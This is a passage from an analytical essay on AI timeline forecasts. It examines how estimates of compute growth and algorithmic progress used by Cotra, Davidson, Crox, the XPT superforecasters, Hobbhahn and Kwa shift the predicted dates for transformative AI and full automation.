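The threefold figure is much less certain than the figures for compute. Estimates of the yearly gain in pre-training that Epoch AI collected in February 2026 ranged from about 1.1× to 300×. Some researchers pick a level of performance and track the least compute any model needs to reach it, often using only a few models. Others fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho and colleagues used this second method and assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption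 could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. A correction that large would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13%, less than Cotra assumed.

Direct comparisons make such an extreme correction unlikely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI infers a gain of 2–5× a year from this and similar pairs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply halving times of 6, 7½ and 8 months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they measure different things: one is about training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is an efficiency estimate based on prices.

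Better data may also account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate more of it with other models, which lets a new model reach the same ability with less compute. Whether this reduction comes from data or algorithms doesn't affect a forecast date, as long as it continues. But generating the data also takes compute, which an estimate based only on the final training run omits.

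### Why Alexander and Crox disagree about the original forecasts

Alexander took his figures from John Crox, who updated Davidson's takeoff model with Epoch AI's data in 2025. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, when it actually grew 10.7×. He says they were close on spending and prices, and most of the error came from algorithms. Crox, however, finds large errors in both compute and algorithms, and gives growth rates of 2.5× for the original takeoff model and about 12× for actual growth.

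The 3.6× figure is consistent with Davidson's written report. The report's annual growth rates before 2030 are 2.1× for spending on the largest run, 1.3× for compute per dollar and 1.3× for algorithmic efficiency, which multiply to 3.6×. The figure could also be a mistake, because Alexander gives the same number for the actual growth of raw compute.

Crox's 2.5× comes from the default settings of the interactive model. These assume that the world economy grows 3% a year, the share of output spent on chips grows 19%, and the share of chips used for training grows 55%, so spending on training grows 1.9× a year. Research spending makes algorithms about 1.24× as efficient each year. To reach a total of 2.5×, hardware has to improve by only about 6% a year, much less than the 30% in Davidson's report. Slower hardware progress is the main reason the two totals differ, followed by slower growth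 in spending.

| Version | Raw compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020–2025 | 5.2× | 1.3× | 6.8× |
| Cotra, from 2025 | 1.9× | 1.3× | 2.4× |
| Davidson's report, 2022–2030 | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× |
| Interactive takeoff model | 2.0× | 1.24× | 2.5× |
| Actual growth, Alexander | 3.6× | 3× | 10.7× |
| Actual growth, Crox | 4–5× | 3× | about 12× |
| Actual growth, with Epoch AI's newest compute figure | 5× | 3× | 15× |

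The two figures for actual growth differ because their components are defined differently. Epoch AI's breakdown of the physical causes of compute growth shows the number of chips rising 1.7× a year, chip speed 1.4× and the length of training runs 1.5×. These rounded figures multiply to 3.57×, and tripling that for algorithmic progress gives Alexander's 10.7×. If Alexander's numbers come from this breakdown, he compared the forecasters' growth in spending with growth in the number of chips, and their growth in compute per dollar with growth in chip speed, regardless of price. Spending in dollars has grown 3.5× a year, which isn't close to Davidson's 2.1×.

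Multiplying the growth rates of the three physical causes also understates total growth, because Epoch AI's data for each cause covers different models. Epoch AI's direct estimate for the same models is 4.2× a year, and Crox used a direct estimate of this kind.

This changes how much of the error to attribute to algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall with Alexander's figures and a little over half with Crox's. They account for all of it in Cotra's forecast for 2020–2025, since raw compute grew as fast as she assumed. The gap between 1.3× and 3× a year compounds to a factor of about 65 over five years. Alexander's conclusion is therefore right for Cotra's forecast up to 2025, and Crox's is closer to right for Davidson's.

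Even this division assumes that the two kinds of progress are independent. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the threefold gain happened because training runs grew so quickly.

### A company's compute and its largest run

More recent evidence is mostly about companies' total compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That was also more than it spent in the first half of 2026, according to the company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

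These figures are a good test of the forecasts that were about whole companies. Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027* did well:

| | *AI 2027* | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 12–16 million in operation |
| Leading company's share, end of 2025 | about 8% | 10–15% (OpenAI) |
| Yearly growth of that company's compute | 3.4× | about 4× |
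| Its compute spending in 2025 | about $15 billion | $16 billion |
| Its compute spending in 2026 | about $39 billion | $50 billion |

The spending figures in the *AI 2027* column assume steady growth between Dean's figures for 2024 and 2027. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is what OpenAI has committed to spend.

It is harder to learn about training runs from such totals, because most of the money is spent on other things. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on running models for users. Most research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released, rather than to final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12% and 23%.

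If Anthropic still spends 60% of its compute budget on research, and 10–23% of that on final runs, then at its third-quarter rate of about $40 billion a year, the final runs of all its models combined would cost $2.4–5.5 billion a year. The largest run would cost less. These shares come from different companies and years, so the range is rough.

Total spending can also grow at a different rate from spending on final training runs. If total spending quadruples in a year but the research share falls from 60% to 40%, research spending grows only 2.7×. If the share of research spending that goes to final runs also halves, spending on those runs grows just 1.3×. Both changes are plausible for a company that has rapidly growing revenue and is automating its research. The shares could also rise, in which case spending on final runs would grow faster than total spending.

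Spending can also rise faster than the compute it buys when companies pay more per FLOP to get compute quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter costs were for short-term compute. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, possibly at a large premium, according to Epoch AI.

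OpenAI's data avoid this problem because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. Capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year. This isn't directly comparable with the 5× growth in training compute, which also depends on how long runs last and what share of the chips they use. If runs also became 1.4× longer each year and used a constant share of the company's chips, training compute would grow 5.6× a year. OpenAI's expansion was therefore fast enough to sustain the historical trend in training runs, but this doesn't show that its runs followed the trend.

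Even the total depends on what counts as a company's compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. Including these chips might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from this service since April 2026, which weakens the case for counting them. A forecaster who included them one year and excluded them the next would underestimate the growth in OpenAI's compute.

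### Undisclosed training runs

Developers of the leading closed models have published little about their training compute since early 2025. Grok 4 is the largest publicly known training run, but there may have been larger ones since. The 5× trend is therefore well supported up to mid-2025 and mostly an extrapolation afterwards.

Researchers can fill some gaps by inferring compute from performance. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10²⁵. These estimates are reasonable for judging a model's rough size, but they are circular as evidence about algorithmic progress. If a developer finds a way to get the same score with half the compute, the estimate will stay the same and the data won't show the improvement.

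The largest run also no longer reliably produces the best model. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model. Developers also used a lot of compute for experiments before committing to large runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any other model at the time but wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals. In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

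The largest runs appear to have fallen behind the trend since then. If they had kept growing 5× a year from Grok 4, the largest would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. That run would cost roughly $6 billion, even if the price of compute had fallen as fast as chips improved. By the rough estimate above, Anthropic spends less than that on all its final runs in a year. A developer could still have paid for such a run by giving training a larger share of its budget, and outsiders might not know.

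## How far forecast dates move when growth assumptions change

When a forecaster assumes the wrong growth rate for compute, the error in the forecast date depends on how far the training requirement is above current compute and on whether growth slows before anyone reaches it.

If compute grows steadily, the time needed to reach a compute requirement is inversely proportional to the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. Davidson's median requirement was roughly 12 OOMs above the largest known training run of 2022. Crossing 12 OOMs takes 30 years if effective compute grows 2.5× a year, the default in the interactive takeoff model, and 11 years if it grows 12× a year, Crox's estimate of actual growth.

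Raising the growth rate by 10%, measured in OOMs a year, shortens the wait by about 3 years at the slower rate and 1 year at the faster one. Mistakes about the compute requirement also move the forecast date less when growth is fast. Each additional OOM required adds 2.5 years at the slower rate and 11 months at the faster one.

Overestimating compute growth causes a larger error in the forecast date than underestimating it by the same amount. A forecaster who assumes growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year will expect a 10-OOM gap in compute to close in about 17 years. If growth turns out to be 0.8 OOMs a year, the gap will close about 4 years sooner, but if it turns out to be 0.4, the gap will take about 8 years longer to close.

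### When growth slows before AI arrives

Suppose effective compute grows at a fast rate g₁ for s years and then at a slower rate g₂, and the gap to the requirement is D OOMs. If the slowdown comes before the requirement is met,

**years to wait = s + (D − g₁ × s) ÷ g₂**

An extra year of fast growth covers g₁ OOMs, which would have taken g₁ ÷ g₂ years at the slower rate. Subtracting the extra year itself, the arrival date becomes g₁ ÷ g₂ − 1 years earlier. The size of the gap doesn't affect this result, provided growth still slows before the arrival date.

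Counting compute alone, if growth slows from 0.60 OOMs a year to the pre-2010 rate of 0.18, each extra year of fast growth before the slowdown brings the date forward by 2.3 years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, or 0.48 OOMs, before and after the slowdown, the combined rates are 1.08 and 0.66 OOMs a year, and each extra year of fast growth brings the date forward by about 0.6 years.

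In general, if g₁ and g₂ are the rates for compute and a is a steady rate of algorithmic progress, the gain is

**years gained per extra year of fast growth = (g₁ − g₂) ÷ (g₂ + a)**

| Algorithmic progress | OOMs per year | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.3 |
| 1.3× a year, as Cotra and Davidson assumed | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 3× a year | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| 10× a year | 1.00 | 0.4 |

The slowdown removes 0.42 OOMs of growth a year in every row. That is 70% of all growth without algorithmic progress, but only 39% if algorithms improve threefold a year, which leaves enough growth to close the gap fairly soon.

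This is why reversion dates mattered so much in Epoch AI's 2022 projection, which left out algorithmic progress. With an abrupt switch between growth rates, moving the reversion date from 2030 to 2034 meant that Cotra's median requirement was met nine years earlier. If the projection had included algorithms improving threefold a year, the same change could have moved the date the requirement was met by at most two and a half years.

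This result assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute growth slows. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, the ratio of g₁ to g₂ is the same as for compute alone, and each extra year of fast growth is again worth 2.3 years.

More recent figures show how much is at stake. Grok 4, in mid-2025, was about 7 OOMs of effective compute short of Davidson's median requirement. Suppose compute grows 5× a year until the slowdown and 1.4× a year after it, while algorithms improve threefold a year. Leaving out any help from AI in research, the requirement is met in:

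| Compute growth slows at the end of | Algorithms unaffected | Algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2033 | 2040 |
| 2029 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 2030 | 2031 | 2033 |
| No slowdown | 2031 | 2031 |

A slowdown in compute growth at the end of 2028 delays the forecast date by about two years if algorithmic progress is unaffected and by about nine if it slows too. The size of the delay therefore depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute, which is harder to measure than compute growth.

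### The biological anchors model with tournament forecasts

Cotra's model has also been rerun with much slower growth, using forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute held it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions) and 89 experts on existential risk and related subjects.

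Three of the questions were close to inputs in Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each. Hadshar put their median answers into the model and kept Cotra's training requirements. The last column below shows the results first with the slowest plausible value of every input, then with the fastest.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Slowest to fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $10 million to $70 million |
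| Spending doubles every | 2–2.5 years | 8.4 years | 11.2 to 6.7 years |
| Compute prices halve every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 7.5 to 2.6 years |
| Training requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 3.4 to 1.5 years |
| Chance that the compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 7% to 32% |
| Chance by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 31% to 71% |
| Median date | about 2050 | about 2090 | after 2100 to about 2065 |

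Under the superforecasters' median forecasts, raw compute doubles every 33 months, which is slower than it grew before deep learning. Hadshar found that spending growth accounted for more of the 40-year delay than any other input, followed by the fall in compute prices.

The simplified version of Cotra's model used earlier, with hard limits in place of smooth curves, shows how the delay builds up. It gives these dates for the medium-horizon neural network anchor, which has the largest weight:

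| Inputs taken from the superforecasters | Requirement affordable in about |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Algorithmic progress | 2044 |
| Starting cost and starting price | 2047 |
| Price decline | 2054 |
| Spending growth | 2056 |
| Price decline and spending growth | 2070 |
| All of them | 2081 |

Changing the inputs one at a time adds a total of about 26 years to the forecast, while changing them all together adds 37. The superforecasters' largest training run starts 1.2 orders of magnitude below Cotra's, which adds only 4 years at Cotra's growth rate but 11 at the superforecasters' slower rate.

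Faster algorithmic progress makes no difference here because Cotra capped its total gain for this anchor at 3 orders of magnitude. With a halving time of 1.6 years, progress reaches the cap in 2036 instead of 2040, but developers still can't afford the remaining compute until after 2040. The cap probably also explains why Hadshar's results hardly changed with a halving time of 2.7 years, which mimics the adjustment Cotra had made for transformative AI.

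The spending forecast now looks too low. An 8.4-year doubling time implies that the most expensive training run in 2050 would cost about $300 million. Grok 4 probably cost more than that in 2025, and GPT-4's cost had passed the $35 million forecast for 2024 before the tournament ended. According to Hadshar, many forecasters had estimated current costs and multiplied them by a modest factor. Some thought that cheaper compute and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size.

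The questions also didn't match the model's inputs exactly. The price question was about the retail price of a widely used processor, which excludes bulk discounts and some improvements specific to machine learning. The algorithm question covered only image classification and ended in 2030.

The superforecasters did not endorse the result either. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by then, defined as world output growing more than 15% in a single year, was 3.75%. The rerun is therefore best read as a test of how Cotra's model responds to slow growth.

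### Davidson's model with newer growth rates

Crox tested faster growth in a 2025 update of Davidson's takeoff model. In the interactive version, Crox changed one group of inputs to match growth to Epoch AI's data and another to lower the training requirement, first separately and then together.

| Input | Original | Crox |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the share of chips used for training, before wake-up | 55% | 150% |
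| The same, after wake-up | 110% | 150% |
| Yearly growth in the share of resources going to hardware research | 1% | 14% |
| Yearly growth in the share of labour and compute going to software research | 18% | 140% |
| Effective compute for full automation, 2022 algorithms | 10³⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10³² FLOP |

Crox assumed that software research inputs grow 2.4× a year, a figure chosen to make algorithmic efficiency triple each year. With Davidson's returns to software research, the yearly gain is 2.4^1.25 ≈ 3.

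Crox estimated the compute requirement from what AI could already do. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and put their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson's model has a gap of about 6 OOMs between 1% and 100% automation, which puts full automation at about 2 × 10³² FLOP. The 2.5% is hard to verify, but starting from 1% would raise the requirement by only 0.4 OOMs, to 5 × 10³² FLOP.

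The model then gave these dates for full automation of the economy:

| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth rates | late 2034 |
| Training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. But changing the growth rates alone gives a date of late 2034. Crox got 2030 or earlier only by also using the lower requirement.

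Faster growth also moves the date much less than the simple formula suggests. Going from 2.5× to 12× a year saves 19 years in the formula, for a gap of 12 OOMs, but little more than 5 years in the model. One reason is that growth doesn't stay at 2.5× in the original version. Wake-up and automation speed it up long before 2040, which leaves less time to save.

Another reason is the ceiling on the share of the world's chips that developers use for training. With the original settings, this share grows 55% a year from 2022 and reaches the 10% ceiling in about 2029, after growing about 21-fold. Raw compute then grows only about 25% a year until AI speeds things up. At Crox's 150% a year, the share would grow 21-fold in little more than three years. Crox lists no change to the ceiling, so the faster rate probably made the same increase happen sooner without making it larger.

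The newer growth rates alone bring the forecast date forward by about 5 years, and lowering the requirement by 3.7 OOMs alone brings it forward by about 8. Together they bring it forward by only 11. Each OOM takes less time to cross at the newer rates, so the lower requirement then removes 6 years instead of 8. With the tournament inputs, by contrast, slower growth meant that the lower starting point delayed the date by more.

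Crox then wrote three scenarios using a spreadsheet with preset growth rates, partly to allow for a slowdown in spending. He doubted that companies would keep paying for the current pace beyond about 2030 unless AI was very close to AGI.

| Scenario | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 4×, no slowdown | 3×, no slowdown | end of 2026 |
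| Central | 4×, slowing to 2.5× by about 2030 | 3×, slowing to about 2.25× in the early 2030s | about 2028 |
| Conservative | 4×, slowing to 1.5× in the early 2030s | 1.5× throughout | about 2036 |

Growth assumptions account for only part of this ten-year range, because Crox also varied the current level of automation and the size of the gap. In the central scenario, the slowdown has little time to take effect. It reduces the compute of the largest run by about half an order of magnitude by the end of 2028, equivalent to roughly half a year of progress.

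### Growth rates and the training requirement

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes two sets of simulations that differ only in the distribution of the compute needed for full automation. Lowering the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP moves the median date for full automation from 2043 to late 2033 and raises the chance of it happening before 2030 from about 10% to 28%. The median date moves about two years per order of magnitude, close to the 2.2 years in Crox's rerun at the original growth rates.

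Davidson estimated that a more aggressive assumption about software progress would make AGI arrive 2 to 5 years earlier. In this model, correcting the growth rates therefore moves the date about as much as lowering the compute requirement by 2 or 3 orders of magnitude. Cotra's anchors for that requirement differ by up to 13 orders of magnitude, so the requirement remains the larger source of uncertainty.

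Astral Codex Ten argues that differences between the anchors matter little when the total distance is 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), whereas algorithmic progress has exponential effects. The simple formula partly supports this. Over 12 OOMs, raising growth from 2.5× to 12× a year saves as much time as lowering the requirement by 7.6 OOMs at 2.5×. But each OOM takes the same time to cross however large the total distance is, so the 5-OOM difference between the short- and long-horizon anchors still adds 13 years at 2.5× a year and almost 5 at 12×.

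Alexander also points out that keeping only the middle anchor barely changes the model's estimates, because the high and low anchors cancel out. This applies to the median date, but the chance that AI arrives very early or very late depends mostly on the extreme anchors.

One commenter on the tournament comparison said that keeping Cotra's growth inputs but replacing her requirements with more reasonable ones would move the median to around 2030. Another replied that the superforecasters' inputs would still delay that date notably, because they assume spending hardly grows. Under Cotra's requirements, the superforecasters' inputs move the median from 2050 to 2090. The effect of faster growth depends on how far away the compute requirement is. Raising growth from 0.3 to 0.6 OOMs a year brings the date forward by about 3 years if the requirement is 2 OOMs away, and by about 17 years if it is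 10 OOMs away.

### Why fixed growth rates make a forecast too narrow

Cotra's model uses a wide distribution for the training requirement but single values for the rate at which compute prices fall and for each anchor's rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) argues that this makes the model overconfident and that both rates should be distributions that change over time.

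A small example shows the effect. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 8, 12 or 16 OOMs. If growth is certain to be 0.6 OOMs a year, the wait is between 13 and 27 years. If growth is instead equally likely to be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, there are nine possible waits:

| Gap | 0.4 OOMs a year | 0.6 OOMs a year | 0.9 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 OOMs | 20 years | 13 years | 9 years |
| 12 OOMs | 30 years | 20 years | 13 years |
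| 16 OOMs | 40 years | 27 years | 18 years |

The median is still 20 years, but the range has widened to 9–40 years. A forecaster who assumes a fixed growth rate could therefore get the median right but give far too little probability to early and late dates.

The effect of an error in the growth rate also depends on how long the error lasts. If growth differs from its average by a random 0.2 OOMs each year, good and bad years largely cancel, and the typical error after 20 years is about 0.9 OOMs. If the forecaster has misjudged the average by 0.2 OOMs a year, the error after 20 years is 4 OOMs. The mistake about algorithmic progress was a misjudged average, so adding yearly noise to the model would have done little to allow for it.

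Cotra published aggressive and conservative versions of the model, with medians of 2040 and 2090, but the headline probabilities came only from the best-guess inputs. Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis using distributions could have shown that algorithmic progress was a crucial input and assigned more probability to very early AGI.

The distributions would have had to be wide, however. Hobbhahn reran the model with faster algorithmic progress and several other changes:

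| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Compute prices halve every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Computing power the AI needs, relative to a brain | 10× | 0.3× | 0.1× |
| 10th percentile | 2032 | 2025 | before 2025 |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 75th percentile | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 |

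Even in the aggressive version, algorithms improve at most twofold a year, less than the threefold gain Epoch AI measured. A distribution centred on Cotra's value would have needed a long tail to include a threefold gain. Faster growth only partly explains the earlier medians, since Hobbhahn also assumed the AI would need less compute and gave less weight to the genome and evolution anchors.

Hobbhahn's own forecast had a later median (2041) and a wider spread than his best-guess version of the model. He widened the spread by judgement to allow for wars, pandemics, economic crises and the uncertainty about growth that the model left out. By December 2023, he had moved his median to 2030 or earlier and withdrawn his criticism that Cotra was too optimistic about hardware.

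### Growth inputs that move together

Sampling each growth rate independently from its own distribution ignores how the rates affect one another. If algorithms improve quickly, AI products earn more, and developers can raise more money for compute. If progress disappoints investors, spending on compute slows. Independent sampling therefore produces too many cases in which one rate is high and the other low.

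Suppose compute grows by either 0.3 or 0.7 OOMs a year and algorithmic progress adds either 0.2 or 0.5, with each value equally likely. If the two are independent, closing a 10-OOM gap takes 8, 11, 12.5 or 20 years, each with a probability of 25%. If fast compute growth always goes with fast algorithmic progress, it takes either 8 or 20 years, and the probability of each doubles to 50%.

The amount of compute needed to train advanced AI also affects spending. If the requirement is low, useful products arrive early and attract investment. The commenter who expected the superforecasters' inputs to delay the 2030 date added that the superforecasters would probably have predicted higher spending if they had expected a lower requirement. Combining one person's estimate of the requirement with another's spending forecast can therefore produce a scenario that neither considers likely.

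Some links instead narrow the range of outcomes. Rapid spending can push up the price of chips, so each dollar buys less compute. Better algorithms might also let a developer reach the same ability with a smaller training run, as some of the superforecasters expected. Over a decade, these links are probably weaker than the effect of success on investment.

Estimates of the requirement can also depend on past growth. Crox inferred the requirement by adding a fixed gap to existing AI systems' effective compute, which he calculated by assuming that algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2022. A lower rate would reduce both existing systems' effective compute and the inferred requirement by the same amount, so the remaining distance wouldn't change. A sensitivity test that lowered the past rate but kept the requirement at 2 × 10³² FLOP would wrongly show a delay from the lower past rate.

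Davidson's model and *GATE* avoid some of these problems by making investment depend on what AI can do. A forecaster can then vary an assumption that affects investment, such as how much compute is needed to automate a task, and the model calculates the resulting spending. But the forecaster has to estimate how strongly investors respond to AI's capabilities, and there is little evidence about this.

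In the recent AI Futures Model, changing a single setting could still move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The setting determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Partly because of this sensitivity, Thomas Kwa built a simpler alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33, presented in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

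In Kwa's model, compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029, then 2× a year, slowing gradually to 1.25× by 2058. Growth in human research labour also slows sharply after 2029. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. By then, automation has greatly increased the work that each human researcher can support, so research output keeps rising even though compute and staff grow more slowly.

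The date depends most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much more efficient software must become to automate further tasks. Kwa found that dates after 2036 generally require pessimistic values for both. These combinations are rare because he sampled the inputs independently. If each input had a 10% chance of being that pessimistic, both would be that pessimistic in only 1% of simulations. But if both reflect how hard AI research is to automate and improve, their pessimistic values could coincide in up to 10% of simulations.

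METR's sensitivity analysis also keeps compute growth on the same path in every simulation. Kwa found that the relative importance of labour and compute had little effect on the date, which he attributes to both growing quickly. This result might not hold if a shortage of chips or money slowed compute growth well before 2029, when automation would have contributed less.
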